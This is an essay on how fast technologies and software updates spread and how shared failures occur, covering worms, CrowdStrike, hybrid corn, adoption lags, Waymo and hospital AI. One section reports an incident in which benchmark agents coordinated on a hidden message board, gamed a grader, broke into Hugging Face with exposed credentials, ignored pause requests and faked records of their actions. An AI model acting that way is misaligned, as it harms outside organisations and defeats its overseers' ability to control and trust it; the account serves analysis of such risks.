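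On 29 December 2025 attackers got into the control systems of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer emergencies, reported that the attackers damaged controllers at the sites. Some of the controllers still had factory-set logins, the weakness that Mirai had exploited nine years earlier. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms went on producing electricity. CERT Polska judged that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The attackers also tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people, but were stopped by security software of the same general kind as CrowdStrike's.

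These two cases show that people can remotely change or disable physical equipment at many sites, by mistake or on purpose. Neither comes close to the million locks. Thirty wind and solar farms are a small part of a national grid, and the attackers failed to stop even those from generating power.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In all the attacks above, people chose the targets or wrote a program that spread by fixed rules. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without anyone planning it or telling them to.

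OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent in the test gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve hidden data. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what they did. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

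OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of the test's programs were impossible to break into using the specified flaw, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. All the agents fetched software from the same internal server, and one realised it could leave messages there for the others. It began by asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and over about five days some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with a few agents assigning tasks to many others, and developed standard words for telling each other to wait or stop. Some ran experiments to help the group even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test.

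The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden data without using the flaw. They delayed handing in their answers because they had read a paper about the test and believed that the grader would also check their method. Hoping to learn more about the grader, they turned to Hugging Face, using login details they had found exposed on the internet. On 11 July they broke into its servers, and about 700 agents took part. Agents recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but carried on. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier and passed.

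Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. A later technical account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It first tried to investigate the incident with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead.

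### What the agents could do that the worms could not

Slammer's copies could do only what its author had written. An arithmetic error in the program kept each copy from scanning large parts of the internet, and no copy could correct it. OpenAI's agents tried thousands of things that failed, but they kept trying others until something worked.

They were also hard to stop by fixing one thing at a time. Agents had used the same internal server for messages before, and their message board was erased when OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July. Within days, agents started after the rebuild found a different way to leave messages and set up a new board. Deleting the messages and closing one gap had not been enough, because every new copy of the models had the same tendency to look for such gaps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that this tendency came from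 training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

The incident is also evidence on whether copies of one model, like those in Karnofsky's argument, could have the common goal, contact and secrecy they would need to act together. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model. They made contact without permission and shared the goal of beating the grader. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

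They stayed secret largely because people were not paying attention. OpenAI dates the first message of this kind to 12 May. One of its teams noticed message-board activity later that month, but the people who led the response to a related security incident in July did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

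Still, this was not a takeover or an attempt at one. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could stop them. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the message board. Those that did sometimes interfered with one another's work, and one ignored repeated requests to pause a task that was blocking another agent. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

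Many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, so nobody can say how much further the attack would have gone. The investigators also had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as did one of the investigators in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, argues instead that poor monitoring by the people running the agents was a greater concern than the agents' abilities. The missed signs support this view, but it is hardly reassuring, since most organisations now starting to use agents know much less about them than OpenAI does.

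*AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) lists several similar incidents from the same year. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government Medicare portal in June, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In these tests the companies had set their models to practise attacks, often with fewer safeguards than their products have, so the incidents do not show how often an agent that handles email or refunds would do the same.

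### Forty thousand updates and one disaster

People remember these events because they are unusual. Before the failure, CrowdStrike had sent out 10 to 12 update files a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. InformationWeek's *What Did We Learn From CrowdStrike’s Congressional Hearing?* reports that a company executive told Congress the program that checked the files had been in use for over a decade. At that rate, CrowdStrike would have sent roughly 40,000 updates over ten years, one of which caused a disaster.

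A rate based on a single disaster is very uncertain, and the usual 95% range runs from about one in 7,000 updates to one in 1.6 million. The great majority of updates clearly do no serious harm, and many of CrowdStrike's must have prevented harm by detecting new attacks. But a company that sends 11 updates a day sends about 40,000 in ten years. If each update goes to everybody at once, a failure rate of one in 40,000 still produces a disaster about once a decade, even though that rate would be excellent for almost any other product.

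The cases also do not show that shared failures are getting steadily worse. Slammer, now more than twenty years old, is still the fastest in the table, and the OpenAI agents took days. The number of machines affected has grown from thousands to millions, but the number of machines in the world has also grown. The Morris worm probably affected the largest share of connected computers of the five.

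People recovered from all five events, although Mirai faded slowly and some of the files that NotPetya destroyed were never restored. They could recover partly because so much else still worked. The CrowdStrike file reached less than 1% of Windows computers, and the technicians who repaired them had telephones, electricity and transport. None of the events is known to have killed many people, but deaths from delayed treatment are hard to detect. When the WannaCry worm struck English hospitals in 2017, five had to send emergency patients elsewhere. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found no reported increase in mortality, but warned that mortality is a crude measure of harm to patients.

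The record is good evidence that societies can recover from failures that do not adapt to the repair. The engineers who blocked Slammer's traffic did not have to worry that the worm would detect the block and try another route. A capable AI system might do that. So far, the evidence on how well people would cope comes mainly from the incidents of 2026, in which the agents made no determined effort to keep going once people shut them out. A system with a stronger reason to resist could be much harder to stop, or it might depend just as much on the computers it runs on. The older cases cannot settle this, because none of the worms in them could adapt.

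The record of such failures is weak grounds for optimism because it can leave out those that nobody detected. Slammer was easy to find because it flooded the internet with traffic. Moore and colleagues noted in 2003 that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped spreading after ten minutes and stayed hidden on 75,000 machines. Finding it would probably have taken hours or days, and its victims might never have identified many of the infected computers. The OpenAI agents had already begun to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automated grader rather than people, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

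## How quickly past technologies spread

Judging the speed claim requires knowing how fast earlier technologies spread. Economists have measured this since the 1950s, though they have changed what they count.

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Hybrid corn, made by crossing inbred lines of maize, yielded about 15–20% more than the varieties American farmers had grown before. Seed companies began selling it in quantity in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) asked why some parts of the United States switched so much earlier and faster than others. He plotted the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed over time and found an S-shaped curve almost everywhere. A few farmers tried the seed, then most switched within several years, and the rest followed slowly.

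He summarised each area with a logistic curve, in which the share of land under hybrid seed in year *t* is

*Y* = *K*/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*))).

*K* is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The slope, *b*, sets how fast the share rises, and *a* shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The share reaches half of *K* in the year −*a*/*b*, which is when it rises fastest.

Griliches explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that an area with a slope of 1 takes four years to go from planting hybrid seed on 12% of its corn land to planting it on 88%, while an area with a slope of 0.5 takes eight. A county with a slope of 1, a ceiling of 100% and its halfway point in 1938 would have hybrid seed on 2% of its corn land in 1934, 12% in 1936, 88% in 1940 and 98% in 1942.

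One explanation for the shape is that farmers copied one another. On a logistic curve the share grows at a rate of *bY*(1 − *Y*/*K*), which depends on how many farmers already use the seed and how many have yet to switch. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slows again at the end because few farmers are left to persuade. But adoption can also follow an S-curve if farmers differ in how much they stand to gain, so we can't tell from a good fit why they adopted. Griliches stressed profit, since an extra 15–20% is worth more on land that already yields well. In *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, Sutch argues that many later adopters switched because of the droughts of 1934 and 1936, and that better varieties kept adoption going.

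Breeders also had to develop different hybrids for different places, because a plant suited to Iowa might fail in Alabama. Parts of Iowa had hybrid seed on a tenth of their corn land by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia took until after 1948. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was under hybrid seed, but on the dry western edges of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota the share had leveled off at 30–60%, because the extra yield often didn't repay the cost.

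Hardly any farmer planted hybrid seed on all his corn land the first time. This caution and the slow work of local breeding gave people some time to discover faults. They had much less time in the steep middle of the curve, when adoption was fastest. If a fault took four years to appear, and farmers in an area with a slope of 1 began to watch for it when the seed covered 12% of their corn land, they would have found it when the seed covered 88%.

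Seed companies eventually bred the same trait into most American corn hybrids to avoid removing tassels by hand. The trait made the plants vulnerable to one strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15% of the national crop in 1970. Hybrid corn had been common for three decades by then, so the disaster is better evidence about the risk of uniformity than about the risk of rapid spread.

### Arrival and intensity of use

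Griliches measured the share of potential users who had adopted a technology. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) describes two drawbacks of this measure. It requires records on individual farms or firms, which most countries have for a few technologies at most. It also counts a firm as an adopter whether one worker or every worker uses the technology.

They prefer measures such as card payments per person, which is the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder. If 40% of people have a card and use it an average of 50 times a year, there are 20 payments per person. If the same cardholders start using it 100 times a year, the figure doubles to 40, even though the share of people with a card hasn't changed.

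Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, collected data on the spread of about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. Most technologies no longer followed an S-curve once the measures included how much people used them. After buying its first car, a household can still buy a second or drive further, so use has no obvious ceiling.

Comin and colleagues also measured the gaps between countries in years. France took 45 years to reach the number of telephones per person that the United States had in 1910. Brazil took 65 years and India 90, and Tanzania had still not reached it when the researchers wrote. A gap like this may reflect late arrival, light use or both.

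To separate the two, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn developed a method that estimates the *adoption lag*, the years from invention to arrival. Later work with Martí Mestieri added *intensity of use*, which compares countries' use after arrival and allows for national income. Records seldom give the date of a country's first telephone, so the researchers infer it from later growth. In simplified form, their curve is

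log of use = *c* + *gt* + *h* ln(*n* − *A*),

where *t* is the calendar year, *n* is the number of years since the invention and *A* is the adoption lag. The last term grows quickly just after the technology arrives and then more and more slowly. Its growth rate is *h*/10 a year after ten years and *h*/20 after twenty. If this part of the growth halves between 1950 and 1960, the technology must have arrived in 1940. For the telephone, which dates from 1876, that would be a lag of 64 years. The height of the curve, *c*, provides the estimate of intensity.

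*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies and 139 countries, and reports an average adoption lag of 42 years. Over two hundred years, poor countries partly caught up with rich ones in how soon they got a new technology, but fell further behind in how much they used it.

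### From spindles to 4G

The newest estimates come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a background study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report. The study extended the earlier data to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding renewable energy, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The average lag was 41 years.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) | Countries with a usable estimate |
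|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning yarn | 1779 | 117 | 25 of 34 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 32 of 53 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

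The averages hide large differences between countries. A tenth of the countries in the telephone estimate had telephones within about a year of the telephone's invention, while another tenth got them only after 92 years or more.

Across all the technologies, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention, which compounds to two-thirds shorter over a century. The fitted line gives a lag of about 77 years for a technology invented in 1820 and about 26 years for one invented in 1920.

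Solar power and electric cars lie far above the line. WIPO attributes much of the difference between technologies to the infrastructure they need. Electric cars need charging stations and stronger grids, while software can use the existing internet. Cost and bulk matter too. Germany was the first country to get 1% of its electricity from solar panels, 54 years after the first silicon cell. For the first 29 of those years, the panels were not on the market.

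People also seem to adopt many products faster within a country than they used to. WIPO cites Christophe Van den Bulte's study of 31 electrical goods that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a new product could take more than a decade to spread from a few homes to nearly all. By the 1980s this took about half as long, partly because people had higher incomes and the goods could use existing networks, as televisions did.

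Intensity of use has changed less. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A second calculation in their paper gives 44%, so it is probably best to say "about half". Their advanced group contains only 17 countries and leaves out Spain, Ireland and Singapore, so "developing" here means nearly everywhere else. The gap between the richest and poorest countries must be larger. It is especially wide for cars, telephones and harvesting machines, which cost a lot per user.

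### Forty years to rebuild the factories

Americans began using electricity soon after it went on sale, but took decades to adopt it widely. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The motors' share passed 50% in about 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

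In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. At first, factory owners who bought a large electric motor put it where the engine had been. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance away, but its looms stayed in the same places.

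Owners next split the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, one-story building with the machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Managers could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

Few owners would demolish a working mill to get these benefits. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start largely to old factories that were still too useful to replace. Electricity prices fell from about 1914, and companies invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

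Electricity probably wasn't the only cause of these gains. Wages rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, and David and Wright think this gave employers another reason to reorganise. Still, electric motors had brought very little visible benefit by 1900, although factories had used them for 17 years.

Once machines had separate motors, a broken shaft no longer stopped the whole room. But factories increasingly bought their power from central stations, so a fault at one station could stop many factories at once. This danger was small when motors did 5% of the work, but became large as their share rose to 80%. Harm from dependence therefore grows as people use a technology more, while misuse can begin as soon as the technology arrives.

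### How far to trust the lags

Fink and colleagues had data on 2,233 pairs of a country and a technology, but only 57% of their estimates were both plausible and precise. They discarded an estimate if it put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention or was too statistically uncertain. They kept nearly all the estimates for personal computers, but only 49 of 139 for the telephone and 20 of 117 for fertiliser. The average lag of 41 years covers only the pairs whose estimates were kept, and the excluded pairs may have had much longer or shorter lags.

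The choice of invention date matters even more for some technologies. For electric cars, Fink and colleagues count from a General Motors prototype of 1973, so an average lag of 37 years puts the typical arrival in 2010. Electric taxis were running in New York in 1897, and counting from then would give a lag of 113 years. Counting from the Tesla Roadster of 2008 would give a lag of two years, the same as for 4G.

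The start dates also mark different stages of development. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a laboratory cell, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after years of development. This makes the contrast between them look larger than it was. The same problem affects AI, since ChatGPT's lag is days when counted from its launch and decades when counted from the first neural networks.

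The mobile figures have another weakness, because they count everyone who lives within reach of a network, including those without a phone. On this measure, developing economies use 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones, which Fink and colleagues take as evidence that poorer countries have leapfrogged older technology. I doubt the figure can support this. The method compares use with an expected level that rises with income, but coverage can't rise above 100% of the population. If networks reach nearly everybody in both a rich country and a poor one, the poor one can score higher simply because its income is lower.

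Only three of the 31 technologies date from after 1990, and all three are mobile networks. An operator can often put 4G equipment on masts it built for 3G, so the short lags may partly reflect upgrades to old networks. The study also could not have found a 50-year lag for a network that opened in 2009. The summary figures for this period are doubtful too, because the paper's abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies from after 2000, but the only two in its table, 3G and 4G, have average lags of seven and two years.

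The general shortening of adoption lags is still probably real. Personal computers and mobile phones both date from 1973 in the data, which left decades for long lags to appear, but both averaged 14 years and hardly any country took more than 19. Even before anyone added 3G or 4G to the data, Comin and Hobijn had found that newer technologies arrived faster.

### Slow equipment and fast networks

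This history gives some support to people who find the spread of AI harmless. If a new use of AI needs new cars, robots or power lines, it will probably take many years to reach most of the world, and longer to change how people work. Electric cars and solar panels spread slowly even though the world already had excellent communications. The history also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will need time to change their workflows, since factory owners needed about forty years to change theirs.

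But the same history weakens the argument that people have always coped with ubiquitous machines, because they had decades to learn about most of them. The United States had a national code for safe electrical wiring in 1897, when only a few percent of homes had electric light. If electricity had reached nearly every home in two years, most of the wiring would have been installed before anyone had written the rules.

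The record of fast-spreading technologies is short and mixed. The internet and mobile networks spread within a few years without a catastrophe, which is mildly reassuring. But the Morris worm appeared when very few people were online, only five years after the date Fink and colleagues use for the internet's invention.

Fast spread is also less worrying if the checks come first. According to WIPO, a genetically modified crop takes an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. After approval it can spread very quickly. Modified cotton covered 80% of South Africa's cotton land within five years. Together these stages take more than twenty years, but most of that time passes before farmers depend on the crop. An average lag from discovery to widespread use doesn't show whether a technology was tested before it spread or was sold for twenty years before anybody tested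 it.

All of these figures describe how long people took to get something they didn't have, such as a seed, a motor or a signal from a new mast. A robot that folds laundry will have to spread the same way, because somebody must build and deliver each one, but a new function for a phone people already own doesn't have to.

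## How quickly new functions spread to machines already in use

A phone maker can add a new function to phones people already own by writing the software and sending it out. It doesn't have to build and ship new phones or persuade people to buy them. If rapid spread is dangerous anywhere, it should be dangerous here, because the maker can send new software to millions of devices.

### Ten million thermostats

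Suppose a country has ten million thermostats of one make, and the manufacturer wants to add a new function to all of them. If the function needs new hardware, it spreads only as owners replace their thermostats. If they replace 800,000 a year, half the thermostats will have the function after six and a quarter years, and all of them after twelve and a half.

If the function needs only software, the maker can send it to the thermostats already on the wall. Suppose that each day, 10% of the thermostats still without the update install it. After *n* days the share that have it is

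1 − 0.9^*n*,

which passes half on the seventh day and 95% on the twenty-ninth.

| Time since release | Thermostats reached by replacement | Thermostats reached by update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,200 | 1,000,000 |
| 7 days | 15,300 | 5.2 million |
| 29 days | 63,600 | 9.5 million |
| 1 year | 800,000 | practically all |

The update reaches more thermostats on its first day than replacement does in a year. If the new function has a fault that takes 30 days to appear, replacement will have brought the function to about 66,000 households by then, and the update to 9.6 million.

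Most of the delay with software comes before release. Suppose the maker needs 18 months to write and test the function, and a regulator takes six more to approve it. An update would then bring it to half the thermostats two years and a week after work began, while replacing old thermostats with new ones would take eight and a quarter years to reach half. The update is only about four times as fast when measured from the start of work, but nearly 350 times as fast when measured from release. The whole period matters to someone waiting for a useful function, but the time after release matters more to someone worried about harm, because the function can't turn off anyone's heating until it is released. The two years before release protect people only if somebody uses that time to look for faults.

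Some thermostats will never get the update, because they are too old to run it, have lost their connection or belong to people who refuse it. If these make up 15% of the total, the update never gets past 85%, but it still reaches half of all the thermostats on the ninth day instead of the seventh. Refusal and old hardware therefore do little to slow a bad update.

### How fast people install real updates

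Real update rates vary widely around the example's 10% a day. The table below converts some measurements into the constant daily rates that would have produced them. *Ninety percent updated in a week* (2023) describes a desktop program with about a thousand users. The other figures are for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and come from MacRumors' *iOS 13 Now Installed on 55% of iPhones* (2019), the technology site VentureBeat and the marketing agency Gupta Media.

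| Update | Measured uptake | Share of remaining devices updating each day |
|---|---|---|
| Small desktop program, 2023 | over 90% in about a week | 28% |
| iOS 14.4, 2021 | 70% in 20 days | 6% |
| iOS 13, 2019 (phones up to four years old) | 55% in just under four weeks | 3% |
| iOS 12, 2018 | 70% in 77 days | 1.6% |
| iOS 14.5, 2021 | 16% in 20 days | 0.9% |

The example is therefore optimistic for phone operating systems. At 6% a day, an update takes 12 days to reach half the phones, and at 1.6% it takes about six weeks. The rate is also rarely constant. Uptake of iOS 14.5 later rose above 80%, and uptake of iOS 14.3 had jumped around day 30. Apple usually offers a new version to people who look for it before phones start installing it automatically, which probably explains much of this variation. If so, the maker has a good deal of control over how fast updates spread.

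Android phones got new operating systems much more slowly, and VentureBeat's writer suspected that many people got a new system only by buying a new phone. Among those people, a function that needed the new system spread only as fast as they replaced their phones. But many functions need only a new version of an app, and some need nothing new on the phone.

More devices also stay out of date than a constant update rate would predict. If 10% of the remaining thermostats updated each day, fewer than 300 of the ten million would lack the update after 100 days. Rula, Richter and colleagues (2020), in *Who's left behind?*, examined requests to a large content-delivery network, a set of servers that delivers websites and files to users. On some platforms, up to 25% of requests came from software more than 100 days out of date, and 16% from software more than 300 days out of date. Old versions were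 more common in less developed regions, but they accounted for at least a tenth of requests in every country. Millions of devices can therefore go without a repair for a year, even though a popular function can reach most of the world in weeks.

Recall figures allow a rough comparison between updating cars over the air and repairing them at a garage. By the fifth quarter of a recall, owners had obtained repairs for 60% of the vehicles that major makers of cars and light trucks recalled between 2014 and 2018, according to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Tesla's 2023 recall of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which needed only an update, reached 96.5% of 362,758 cars within two years, according to NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025. Toyota's nine recalls on the same list all passed 90%, so over-the-air delivery can't be the only way to reach a high rate. NHTSA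 also warns against comparing recalls, because the age of the vehicles and the supply of parts differ. The list gives completion rates only after two years, so it doesn't show how quickly Tesla's update spread within that time.

### Access in days, use in years

Anyone with a browser and an account can use ChatGPT without installing anything. WIPO reports that it had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, while the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world. The contrast is real, but the figures aren't directly comparable. One user is enough for a country to count, and adoption lags for older technologies are usually measured from an invention, not from a product's release. ChatGPT was also available through phones and networks that people had spent decades buying and building.

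Use of AI has grown much more slowly than access to it. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. In that half-year, the share was 24.7% in the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North and 14.1% in the rest, even though a website costs nothing to distribute. According to the European Union's statistical office, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some kind of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The share ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

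Narayanan and Kapoor summarise this gap in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* as "deployment is not diffusion". They want to know how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They give the example of "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added these to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

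The example became weaker in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically sent harder questions to a thinking model. Within days, according to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, the share of free users who used a thinking model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Use rose because OpenAI had changed the default, without people learning a new skill or changing their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the change as a sign that AI companies have turned their attention to products. It also suggests that slow-changing habits hold back a new function only while people have to choose to use it.

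### The argument about speed

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They cite a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will suffer abuse. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay largely to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will fail.

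A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years, but they cost far more to try. Most people also used AI so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project thinks this evidence comes from the most cautious users, and that the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a prediction tool has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can type the treatment plan into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use happened without the employer's approval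 and sometimes against its rules. The group also doubts that hours of use measure importance. It mentions press reports, which the government denied, that a chatbot may have supplied the formula for American tariffs in 2025, in which case one short session affected most of world trade.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a doctor who "uses AI" may only be dictating notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% figure dates from about the same time, so growth can't explain the difference. The two surveys must have used different questions or covered very different groups of doctors, and neither can safely be generalized to all doctors.

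Later figures support each side on different points. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to reach 200 million, which they read as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters. It now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so the slowdown did not last. The share of working hours spent using AI has grown less. A later survey by the economists who produced the 2024 figures put adoption at about 55% of American adults in August 2025, and AI's share of working hours at 5.7%, which is clearly higher than in 2024 but still small.

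### A hospital tool that spread before anyone outside had tested it

Narayanan and Kapoor's main medical example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released it in 2018. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They think this shows why high-stakes uses of AI spread slowly.

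The tool itself spread fairly quickly, and hundreds of hospitals had installed it before researchers at several health systems found its weaknesses. Most of these hospitals already used Epic's records system, so the tool was an added function in their existing software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

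Epic released a better version of its sepsis alert software in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. When they set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the new version's alerts were correct, depending on the health system, compared with 7–14% of the old version's. The new version was more accurate at all four, though most of its alerts were still false.

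This history fits neither account well. The hospitals were conservative about the method, since the original was a simple statistical model of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but they were not cautious about installing it. The institutions chose it themselves, whereas the AI Futures Project's account might lead one to expect individual doctors to bring it in without the hospital's knowledge. Diffusion was slow only later, when organisations kept the weaker version for three years after a better one was available. Slow diffusion protects people when it delays a bad tool, but it can also harm them by delaying the replacement.

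Hospitals have since added AI faster. *The deployment has already happened* (2026) reports that Providence, an American hospital group, launched twelve of Epic's AI tools in April 2026, and that CommonSpirit Health, which has more than 150 hospitals, runs about 250 AI tools. Some of the most widespread tools are scribes that write up conversations with patients, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much medical use is mundane. But Providence's launches show that adoption need not take decades.

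### Waymo's cars

Driverless taxis are better evidence for slow spread. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has some of the most capable driving software in the world and can send it to every car it owns. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. But its whole fleet is 4,488 vehicles in a country with nearly 300 million. Tesla's 2023 recall covered about 80 times as many cars, because Tesla had sent its software to vehicles that customers had already bought. Unlike Waymo's cars, those cars still needed a driver to watch the road.

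Waymo has to obtain each car, map each city and satisfy each regulator. It can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides in a few months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis (Claims Journal, 2026). Its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in February 2026 that it would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. In mid-November the company was still giving its weekly total as "over half a million". The true number is probably higher, because weekly driverless miles grew from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November (FutureSearch, 2026). But miles are a poor measure of rides, since nearly half of those in California are driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

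A software fix can take Waymo months to deliver, even to its own cars. On 8 May 2026 one of its taxis stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind other vehicles, moved forward and hit a car. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) dates the start of the update to mid-September, and Waymo finished it on 6 November. The company spent about four months preparing the update and seven weeks installing it, although there were no private owners who could refuse or forget to install it. That caution is probably wise for software that steers a car.

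Waymo withdrew a different function, freeway driving, much faster. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo soon stopped freeway trips across the country. At the end of November, the company was still working on a repair.

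An update can also reach every car without solving the problem. In 2025 Waymo changed its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and it said every affected car had the new version by that November. Yet most of the incidents NHTSA is now investigating happened after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

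### More code, few more products

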